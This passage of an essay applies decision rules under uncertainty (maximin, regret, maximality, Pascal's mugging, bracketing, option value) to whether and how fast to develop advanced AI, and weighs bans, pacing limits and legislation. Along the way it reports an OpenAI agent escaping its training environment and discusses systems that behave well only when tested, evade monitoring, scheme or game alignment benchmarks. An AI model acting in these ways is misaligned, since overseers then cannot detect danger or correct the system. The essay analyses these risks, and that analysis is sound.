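The main objection to maximin is that it depends only on each option's worst outcome, however unlikely. It would still pick testing if future A had a one-in-a-billion chance and proceeding were worth a billion in future B. A loss that nobody can prevent can also change the choice, even though it gives no reason to prefer one option over another. Suppose a war in future B will take away 200 whatever the decision-maker does. The worst outcomes are then −140 for proceeding, −280 for halting and −190 for testing, so maximin switches from testing to proceeding.

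A defender can reply by limiting the pessimism to credences that the evidence supports. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) discusses Γ-maxmin, a rule that compares options by their lowest expected value across a range of credences. If *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the lowest values are −52 for proceeding, −41 for halting and 3 for testing, so the rule picks testing. It no longer gives much weight to a one-in-a-billion danger, though the war would still make proceeding come out narrowly ahead.

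Γ-maxmin handles Elga's two bets well. Someone who has taken the first bet will take the second, because the pair guarantees a gain of 5, while someone who has refused the first will refuse the second, because its expected value could be as low as −2.5. A person who foresees both offers will therefore take both.

But the rule can also make people pay to avoid free information. Suppose you hold a ticket that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and future A happens, or if it lands tails and A doesn't. The ticket has an expected value of 5 whatever *p* is. Once you see the coin, the ticket's expected value depends on *p* and could be as low as 3, whichever way the coin landed. If someone will offer you 4 for the ticket, you want to keep it now but will want to sell it after seeing the coin. You would therefore pay up to 1 not to look. Mogensen concludes that this much pessimism may be rationally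 permissible but surely isn't required.

### Minimising the largest regret

An option's *regret* in a given future is the value of the best option in that future minus its own. In future A, halting would have been best, so the regret is 150 for proceeding and 50 for testing. In future B, proceeding would have been best, so the regret is 140 for halting and 50 for testing. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, and that option is again testing. The unavoidable war doesn't affect this rule, because it lowers every value in its column by the same amount.

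A problem with the rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. If testing is unavailable, the rule picks halting, because its largest regret is 140, against 150 for proceeding. Adding a reckless way of proceeding, worth −300 in future A and +80 in future B, raises halting's largest regret to 160. Proceeding's stays at 150 and the reckless option's is 350, so the rule now picks proceeding, although the values of proceeding and halting haven't changed.

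A defender of the rule can answer that halting does give up more in future B if a gain of 80 was possible there. This is reasonable when the reckless option was a serious one. An option the decision-maker would never have taken should not be on the list, but then the result depends on a judgement about which options are serious. Anyone who wanted a particular result could try to get it by arguing about what belongs on the list.

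### Permitting whatever no alternative clearly beats

*Maximality* is the rule that an action is permitted unless some alternative is better under every admissible probability function. If *p* may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, maximality permits all three options, because proceeding is best at 0.3, testing at 0.5 and halting at 0.7. If the evidence narrowed the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, testing would be best throughout, and maximality would forbid the other two.

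Critics object that the rule permits too much. Mogensen compares the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which can save a young child's life for about $4,500. He argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good, and whose credences are imprecise enough, may give to either, because the remote effects of saving a life are so hard to judge.

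Maximality can also permit an option that isn't best at any credence. The half-hearted slowdown, worth −20 in both futures, is one example if testing is unavailable. A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls the *liberal rule*, permits only options that are best under at least one admissible probability function.

However, the liberal rule forbids a common and apparently reasonable kind of caution. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they prefer bets whose chances they know. No single probability for black makes both preferences correct, so the liberal rule rejects this pair of preferences, while maximality allows it.

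The best defence of maximality is that it ranks one option above another only when the evidence supports doing so. It is therefore a good test of whether a decision is defensible, but it offers little help to someone who has already found all three options defensible. They would have to choose for some other reason, such as a promise to regulators.

### Why a compromise is not always safe

The cautious rules favour testing because of the values in the table, which depend on how good the tests are. Suppose that catching the danger in future A is worth 25 and missing it is worth −100. Testing then has an average value of 0 in that future if the tests catch the danger 80% of the time, but −50 if they catch it only 40% of the time. Applied to the averages at the 40% rate, maximin and minimax regret still pick testing, with a worst value of −50 and a largest regret of 100. But at every credence,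 either proceeding or halting now has a higher expected value than testing.

A strict user of maximin would object to averaging. Even good tests sometimes miss the danger, so the worst outcome of testing is −100, and halting is the maximin choice. The maximin choice therefore depends on how finely we divide the outcomes.

A compromise can also combine the drawbacks of both extremes. It might slow a careful developer enough that it loses the lead, yet still fail to stop a dangerous system. If the compromise were worth −85 in both futures, its worst outcome would be worse than halting's −80, and its largest regret would be 145 against halting's 140. Both cautious rules would pick halting, which is better than this compromise in either future.

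If the compromise were worth −60 in both futures, both rules would pick it. But at every credence from 0.3 to 0.7, proceeding and halting each have an expected value above −60. Someone confident that *p* lies in that range should therefore reject the compromise, even without knowing whether to proceed or halt.

### Pascal's mugging

A range from 0.3 to 0.7 leaves out very small probabilities, which can determine a decision if the stakes are large enough. *Pascal's mugging* is a version of Pascal's wager in which the reward or threat is finite rather than infinite.

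Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an enormous number of people if refused. The number can be described briefly in mathematical notation, but writing out its digits would take far more material than the known universe contains. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that gave higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A slightly longer description can specify a vastly larger threat, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Such an AI might let a prankster's threat override every other goal it was given.

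*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger offers to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. He would lose one happy day for an expected gain of 100, so he hands over the wallet.

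The many-gods objection has a counterpart here, since the mugger might kill the people because you *did* pay. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference between the probabilities would determine whether paying is better. Yudkowsky had already made this point in the post, arguing that opposite gods cancel more easily when their rewards are all infinite.

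A more promising reply is that bigger offers are less believable. Earlier in Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger offers 2,000 times the value of the wallet, and Pascal doubts the man has that much money. If the chance of receiving *N* extra days is never more than 1/(2*N*), the expected gain is at most half a day, however large *N* is, and Pascal should keep his wallet.

But a probability that falls this fast may become too small for any evidence to raise it enough. In a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines a shabby stranger who offers to save an astronomical number of lives for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Someone who started with a small enough probability would have to keep believing the offer was bogus, whatever the stranger did next.

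A mugger does not need to claim magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, and relies on the realistic but tiny chance that an everyday action affects humanity's whole future.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, whatever the stakes. Pascal could then refuse the mugger without working out the size of the promised reward.

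It is hard to turn the idea of ignoring small probabilities into a usable rule. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game in which every outcome is improbable. You receive a whole number of dollars from −1 to 998, with each number equally likely. You should play, because you would win $498.50 on average and could lose only a dollar. But each outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, so if you ignored outcomes with probabilities below one in 500, you would ignore all of them and see no reason to play.

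Someone could divide a 1% risk of an AI disaster into 10,000 detailed scenarios, each with a probability of one in a million. If we ignored probabilities below a threshold of one in 100,000, we would ignore every scenario, and so the whole risk. We could apply the threshold to the disaster as a whole, but we would then need a principle for deciding which outcomes to group together.

There is also no obvious place to put the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything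 is less than one in 10²¹.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of three properties. A *reckless* theory gives up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A *timid* theory sometimes refuses any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in its probability. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. In a series of trades that each slightly lower the probability of winning but greatly increase the prize, people who ignore small probabilities have to refuse one trade although it looks just like the ones they accepted.

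Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that rounding small probabilities down to zero need not be arbitrary. Our evidence is often too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, and this can be a good reason to round down. That seems right for the AI that penalises non-helpers, because nobody can estimate its probability precisely. It is a weaker reason to ignore an asteroid impact, which may be just as unlikely, because astronomers can estimate its probability from observations.

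Rounding down also doesn't eliminate small changes in large probabilities. Suppose an engineer can lower the chance of an AI disaster from 10% to 9.9999%. The difference is only one in a million, but both probabilities are far above any sensible threshold. The engineer may have little influence, but the disaster isn't far-fetched like the mugger's magic.

### Whether tiny chances should dominate

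Some philosophers accept that a tiny chance of something good enough can be better than any certain benefit. Their opponents call this view *fanaticism*. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting it is worse than accepting it. One problem with rejecting it is the devil's series of trades. Another, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, is that people who reject it must either reason inconsistently between high and low stakes or be absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability. If someone ignores risks below one in a million, for example, a risk of 1.01 in a million could justify enormous sacrifices, while a risk of 0.99 in a million would justify none.

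Wilkinson adds that if we reject fanaticism, our practical judgements would have to depend on beliefs about distant events we can't affect. One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. The value added by another billion happy lives might then depend on how close the universe already was to the limit, and so on how many happy beings had lived in other galaxies. It would be strange if a government had to work out how many there had been before choosing a policy on AI.

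Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that fanatics have serious problems too. Under the same minimal assumptions, they must prefer any chance of an infinitely valuable outcome to any certain finite benefit. They should therefore spend all their time pursuing infinite value, even if they are almost sure that it's impossible. They could avoid this conclusion if the chances of infinite value always cancelled out exactly, but Barrett thinks that would be suspiciously convenient.

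Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite. This intermediate position is probably the most reasonable, since both sides have awkward consequences. It still allows one rational person to pay the mugger and another to refuse.

### Setting aside the effects we are clueless about

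Another approach is to ignore effects when we can't tell which option they favour, even if those effects are likely. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) calls this *bracketing*. In the simplest version, we set aside everyone for whom we can't say which option is better, and choose whatever is best for the rest.

Their example uses Mogensen's two charities. Giving to Against Malaria is worth 10 to a child whose life it saves, and giving to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 to a child whose wish it grants. The value for future generations is −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after a gift to Make-A-Wish, but could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 after a gift to Against Malaria. The expected value is therefore 6 for Make-A-Wish and between −60 and 15 for Against Malaria, so neither is clearly better. If we set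 future generations aside, Against Malaria is better, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for Make-A-Wish.

Kollin and colleagues argue that this fits the common-sense view that we should act on the consequences we understand. It also gives guidance in cases where maximality permits every option. They prefer a more complicated version because the simple one can recommend an option that is certain to do less good overall. Suppose one option gives 1 to Ann and 10 to either Bob or Carol, depending on an event whose probability is unknown. The alternative gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Carol would get nothing under the first option. We can't say which option is better for Bob or for Carol, so the simple version counts only the effect on Ann and recommends the first. But the alternative always produces a total of 20 instead of 11. The preferred version uses the largest groups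 for which the comparison is clear. In this case the largest group is all three people, so the preferred version recommends the alternative.

Both versions can still rank options in a circle. Suppose there are two people and an event *E* whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | First person | Second person if *E* happens | Second person if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 2 | 10 |
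| *b* | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| *c* | 0 | 10 | 20 |

We can't say whether *a* or *b* is better for the second person, so we consider only the first person and prefer *a*. For the same reason, we prefer *b* to *c*. But whether or not *E* happens, the second person gains more from choosing *c* over *a* than the first person loses, so we prefer *c* to *a*. Someone who started with *a* and traded according to these rankings could end up with something slightly worse than *a*.

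Kollin and colleagues reply that people should evaluate whole plans instead of one trade at a time. They should first rule out plans that are clearly worse when everyone counts, and use bracketing only to choose among the rest, which prevents the loss. For a single choice among all three options, Kollin and colleagues suggest a rule that permits any of them. These answers make the circle less damaging, although it is still odd that *a* can be preferable to *b*, and *b* to *c*, but not *a* to *c*.

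They also argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near term, because we usually know less about effects on the far future. But this doesn't automatically exclude AI risk, since a disaster could harm people alive now. Bracketing can also give results that are hard to accept. Suppose proceeding would give some dying patients a treatment to ease their last months, and they would die before either future A or future B. If we were clueless about how proceeding would affect everyone else, bracketing would tell us to proceed for the patients' sake, however much was at stake for the others.

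Kollin and colleagues also admit that their rule for plans may not always recommend gathering information that would let us consider people we had set aside, even when gathering it seems clearly right. This matters a great deal for AI, where a common proposal is to wait and learn more.

### When waiting is worth it

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting has this value only if evidence will arrive in time, the decision-maker will be able to act on it, and the improvement in the decision is worth more than the loss from delay. For someone with a precise credence, waiting is better than deciding now if

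*q* × (*W* − *V*) > *d*.

Here *V* is the expected value of the best option now. *W* is the average expected value of the best option after the evidence arrives, *q* is the chance that the evidence arrives in time and the decision-maker can act on it, and *d* is the loss from delay.

Suppose again that *p* is 0.5 and research is equally likely to move it to 0.3 or 0.7, but the research takes a year. The best option now is testing, so *V* is 5. After the research, the decision-maker would either proceed or halt, so *W* is 11.5, as before. If the research is certain to succeed, waiting is worthwhile as long as the loss from delay is less than 6.5. If there is only a 60% chance of getting usable evidence in time, the limit falls to 3.9.

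The same research was worth 26.5 when the only options were proceeding and halting. It is worth less with testing available because testing is already a fairly good option when the decision-maker doesn't know which future is coming. Weaker evidence may be worth nothing. If the research could move *p* only to 0.4 or 0.6, testing would be best either way, and the decision-maker would have waited a year to make the same choice.

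A delay can also make the remaining options worse. Suppose rivals catch up during the wait, so proceeding after the research would be worth 20 in future B instead of 60. At a credence of 0.3, proceeding would then have an expected value of −16, so the decision-maker would test instead, which is worth 7. Halting is still worth 11 at a credence of 0.7, so *W* falls to 9 and waiting is worth at most 4, even if testing and halting keep their full value.

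Halting is a good way to wait only if the decision-maker can resume later without having lost too much. Proceeding can also remove options, for example if it means releasing copies of a system that nobody can recall. Some evidence about how a system behaves may come only from building and testing it, in which case a decision-maker who halts to wait for that evidence will never get it.

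## Whether opposed scenarios should change AI development now

These difficulties can seem to justify ignoring AI scenarios altogether. On this view, for every scenario that favours slowing AI down, another favours speeding it up, so they cancel out. The argument concludes that none of them should affect the decision and developers should carry on as they are.

### Why opposed scenarios still matter

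Reversing a story's ending may make it much less plausible. The exact opposite of Amodei's swarm scenario would be a swarm that takes over the internet *because* its developer halted, which is much harder to explain. The more serious worry about halting is that a rival takes the lead. That scenario has its own causes and evidence, so we can't assume that it and the swarm scenario cancel out.

The two scenarios would still matter if they balanced exactly. With the values in the payoff table, proceeding and halting are equally good if the credence in future A is 14/29. Each then has an expected value of about −17, while testing has an expected value of about 5. Futures A and B cancel out in the choice between proceeding and halting, but together they are the reason to test, so someone who ignored both would miss that reason.

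The advice to carry on needs a separate defence, because training ever more capable models is also a choice with uncertain effects. If ignorance defeats every argument for changing course, it defeats every argument for continuing too. The advice would also depend on what developers already happened to be doing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. If developers should always carry on as they are, OpenAI was right to keep training before the pause and, once paused, would have been right to stay paused indefinitely.

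Staying on course can have advantages, since changing plans is often expensive, and these should be weighed with everything else. Some of the people closest to the work doubt that these advantages are large enough to justify staying on course. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

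### Stopping everywhere

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty with no end date, under which countries would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

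The best case for this position starts from the fact that developers train a system instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so when it behaves badly there is no faulty line to correct. Developers can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligent system that has the wrong aims.

A global ban also works better in future B than a halt by one company, because rivals stop too. Suppose halting under a treaty everyone kept would be worth −10 in future B instead of −80, since people would lose the benefits of AI but nobody reckless would take the lead. Halting would be the better choice at any credence in future A above 0.32, down from 0.48. If there were an even chance that somebody cheated and took the lead anyway, the threshold would be 0.41.

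To support a ban, a person has to discount the scenarios in which the ban itself does the damage. Bostrom warns that countries might run secret programmes or go to war over accusations of cheating, that the enforcers might acquire the powers of a totalitarian state, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept these risks because they think everyone will almost certainly die without a ban. But the evidence about AI motives doesn't support that much confidence. Carlsmith takes the danger very seriously and still puts the probability of scheming at about 25%. Someone with a similar estimate could favour a ban, but would need good evidence that countries could enforce it without these side effects.

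### Delay and its victims

Bostrom gives the most careful argument that delaying superintelligence would also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and objects to the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

His choice between launching at once and never launching, with its 97% limit on acceptable risk, leaves out the possibility of waiting while the technology becomes safer. He adds this with a formula. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and let *m*₁ be the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces this chance at a steady rate *r*. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect to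 live for

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

more years. The part before the plus sign is the time people expect to live before the launch. The part after it is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is greatest when

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

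or at *t* = 0 if this comes out negative. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is in 9.4 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
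| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

The delays are Bostrom's, and the last column follows from his formula. Waiting stops being worthwhile once another year of ordinary deaths outweighs the expected lives that another year of research would save. The remaining risk at that point equals (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), which depends on how fast research makes AI safer but not on the initial risk. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, the formula favours launching with a 69% chance of killing everyone. Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch, because slow research gains little from each year of delay and fast research soon reduces the risk enough to launch.

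These figures depend heavily on assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. When Bostrom applies a 3% discount rate, which gives each year of life slightly less weight than the year before, the highest acceptable risk for launching now instead of never falls from 97% to 44%. With a 50% risk and no progress in safety, the best choice therefore changes from launching at once to never launching. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the limit rises to 72%.

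If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. Doubling the quality of later life shortens it to 6.7. Accounting for most people's preference for their next ten years over ten years far into a very long life brings it to 8.4.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. He expects it to improve fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. Progress might be rapid for weeks or months, slower for about a year, and then difficult. On these assumptions, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

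In another version, developers don't know how risky their system is and have to rely on tests. Bostrom supposes that the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. A different list would give a different average, so this is the partition problem again. He also supposes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe would fail four times in five. A system that recognised tests and behaved well in them would pass far more often, and developers who followed the best policy in his calculation would launch it too soon.

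The mathematician Olle Haggstrom considers Bostrom's paper a case for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The label fits the paper's advice to hurry towards AGI better than its advice to pause once AGI exists. A more specific objection builds on Bostrom's remark that the risk in his first calculation could also represent the share of humanity that a launch kills. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a further 1,400 years each, the average would rise from the present 40 years to 42, so the launch would count as an improvement. Most people would find that monstrous. Bostrom could answer that someone who didn't know which group they would be in would face the same odds as in the original gamble, but that raises the question of why anyone should accept the original gamble.

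Anyone who favours speed before AGI has to accept that Bostrom leaves out future generations, or argue that this makes little difference. They must also discount futures in which safety research stalls after AGI arrives. Researchers will plausibly learn more from AGI itself than from its predecessors, but how much more is a guess, and the best length for a pause depends on it.

### Losing the lead to a rival

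Other people favour developing AI quickly because somebody worse might otherwise develop it first. Amodei shares this worry about authoritarian states, but he uses it to argue against stopping, and he calls building too fast reckless.

Anyone who argues from this worry to full speed would have to show that even a modest slowdown would lose America its lead, despite its large advantage in computing power. They would also have to show that a rival's AI would be worse than one built in a hurry, which depends on how much hurrying adds to the danger. Proceeding is worth 12 at a credence of 0.3 in future A, but −4 at a credence of 0.4. If hurrying raised the credence from 0.3 to 0.4, it would make things worse even if the rival never caught up.

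The argument from rivals is therefore strongest when the rival is close, is likely to use the technology badly, and would not slow down in return. It is weaker if the system would be dangerous no matter who built it, because a developer who couldn't control a superintelligent system would gain nothing from building it first.

### Slowing down under agreed conditions

Amodei wants AI development to proceed, but more slowly and under rules. He proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, limits on speed to prevent full *recursive self-improvement* (AI systems building ever better successors on their own), and pacing of the most advanced work. He believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

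His case rests partly on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices because they compete for staff and customers. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. This is useful evidence that careful companies can influence careless ones. But it comes from the head of a company with an interest in the conclusion, and companies can copy a practice that attracts staff much more easily than one that requires them to give up a lead.

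A condition can trigger a slowdown only if somebody can tell when it has been met, so supporters of this position have to discount a version of future A in which the danger arrives before anyone detects it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and finds no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to seize control. Companies publish their models' results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

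They must also discount future B, at least for a while. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it ends automatically once a competitor catches up. But at the start of 2026, he thought it was unclear who was leading and estimated the lead at a few months. Conditions that apply to several companies at once would allow a longer delay. This is why Amodei wants legislation and also proposes that the United States coordinate with China while keeping its chip export controls.

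### Measures that help in either future

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid choosing between these positions. They consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable for policy, so they recommend measures that would be worth having across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Better computer security is an obvious candidate. It would make an attack by a swarm of agents less damaging and a system harder for a rival to steal, and the threat from human criminals already justifies the expense.

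If such a measure adds 5 to every outcome in the payoff table, it is worth adopting at any credence. But halting's advantage over proceeding is still 290*p* − 140, so the measure doesn't help anyone choose between them. A government that adopted only measures of this kind would in practice let companies proceed.

The two writers defend that result by claiming that restrictions would probably increase the risk, but this forecast is as uncertain as the ones they reject. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire shows that such harms are possible but not how likely they are.

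The principle that a state must justify its restrictions doesn't require a forecast. But it is harder to apply when a company might harm people who never agreed to the risk, because they can ask for a justification too. Anyone who relies only on broadly useful measures has to discount futures in which those measures are too weak. There is some evidence that defenders can handle today's AI systems, but very little about far more capable ones.

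### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what AI systems were doing. The proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen if one didn't.

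They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a system predicts text, where lower is better. Pachocki had proposed this a few days earlier. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction that systems will acquire further transformative abilities when the logarithm of their perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed score until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a system's written reasoning.

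Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Altman and Brockman's proposal four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using the score as a limit. The proposed score measures only the first stage of training, *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict text. It leaves out the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and assist people.

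Models that predict text about equally well can differ widely in ability. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, Kaplan compares several older OpenAI models using a composite score of ability. GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 127 and 142.5 for ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on how well models may predict text would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

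Kaplan also warns that developers could make the score look worse without making the system weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model built without the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, because that text contains the letter, so it could stay within the limit. They still think a limit would do some good, because a definite number is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, but they prefer other ways of slowing down.

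Prediction errors are also hard to compare between companies. Language models divide text into short pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total prediction error of 1,000 on the logarithmic scale. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.71. The second would appear to be almost at the limit even though it predicts no better than the first. Measuring error per character would remove this difference.

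Kaplan's remaining objection, and the most serious, is that if the limit restricted only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce systems that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, and a limit on pretraining alone could encourage them to reverse that recent decision.

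In future A, an effective limit would give people time to improve monitoring before a dangerous system existed, while a limit on the wrong quantity would make the public feel safer without stopping the disaster. In future B, the result would depend mainly on who joined. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and gives this as a reason for shared rules. A careful developer would not fall behind if all the leading developers observed the limit, but if some did not, it could lose the lead much as it would by halting alone.

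Suppose that a limit is worth 20 in future A if it works and −100 if developers get around it. In future B, it is worth −10 if everyone joins and −60 if an important rival stays out. With a credence of 0.5 in each future, halting is worth −15 and proceeding −20. If everyone joins, the limit is better than either if its chance of working is above two-thirds. If the rival stays out, even a limit that is certain to work is worth only −20, so halting would be better. The limit would therefore need both wide participation and a measure that is likely to work.

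Kaplan would also track a system's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what makes a system dangerous in future A than the ability to predict text. But a system that could evade monitoring might also hide that ability from its testers, so laboratories could measure these abilities less precisely than text prediction. Using both kinds of measure would make sense, with development stopping at whichever limit is reached first.

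### Legislating before the evidence is in

Legislators have to decide whether to act on weak evidence or wait for better. Acting too early may restrict people needlessly or address the wrong danger, but a disaster that a law could have prevented may happen while they wait.

Suppose that a danger is real with probability *p* and would do harm *L*. Let *w* be the chance that clear evidence comes too late to prevent the harm, let *e* be the chance that an early law would work, and let *c* be the law's burden on everyone. If timely evidence would always allow people to prevent the harm, acting early is better when

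*p* × *w* × *e* × *L* > *c*.

With *p* at 0.2, *w* at 0.4, *L* at 100 and *c* at 5, a law certain to work would be worth having, because it would prevent an expected loss of 8. If the law had only an even chance of working, the expected saving would be 4 and waiting would be better. Waiting would also be better if *w* were 0.1, since the evidence would then usually arrive in time. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about legislation because they expect different amounts of warning.

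California's legislature faced this choice in 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for four bills that had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. AB 1864 would require companies that make DNA to order, and manufacturers of the equipment used to make it, to follow federal screening standards. The fourth bill covers chatbots for children and teenagers.

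Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and considers waiting the greater risk. OpenAI endorsed some of these bills only after a recent jump in what its systems could do. A company's request for rules that would apply to itself is some evidence that it is concerned. But the company may also hope to influence the rules, and Lehane wants federal safety requirements to cover only the handful of laboratories with the most capable models.

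In future A, independent assessors might discover a dangerous system before its developer released it, depending on their methods. Cotra worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science does not yet support. Companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to check. An assessor who approved a system after an uninformative test could leave people more exposed than before. Bostrom similarly warns that badly designed regulation could have companies spend their time on paperwork while the real risks remain.

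In future B, the two bills on assessment would do little harm if the assessments were quick, because developers could keep working. They could even help a careful company show that it was careful. If assessments took many months, they would in effect pause only the companies the law could reach. The lack of good methods is therefore a reason to start with rules that produce evidence, such as publishing test results and reporting incidents, and to add mandatory delays once assessors can say what a developer must show to end one.

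The bill on DNA screening is easier to judge because it would make biological attacks harder whether or not the attacker used AI, and it wouldn't slow AI development in either future. Legislators could support it without choosing between A and B, but it wouldn't address agents that escape onto the internet or a rival that takes the lead.

### What a new scenario needs to show

Nobody can reconsider a policy every time someone invents an AI scenario. Before a new scenario affects a decision, its author should be able to describe a *mechanism*, meaning the steps that would lead to the outcome. At least one of the available actions must also make the outcome more likely or more serious than another would. Finally, some evidence must support the scenario more than it supports the opposite scenario. The story of an AI that punishes people who didn't help to build it usually fails this last requirement,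 because almost everything said in its favour could also support an AI that punishes the people who did.

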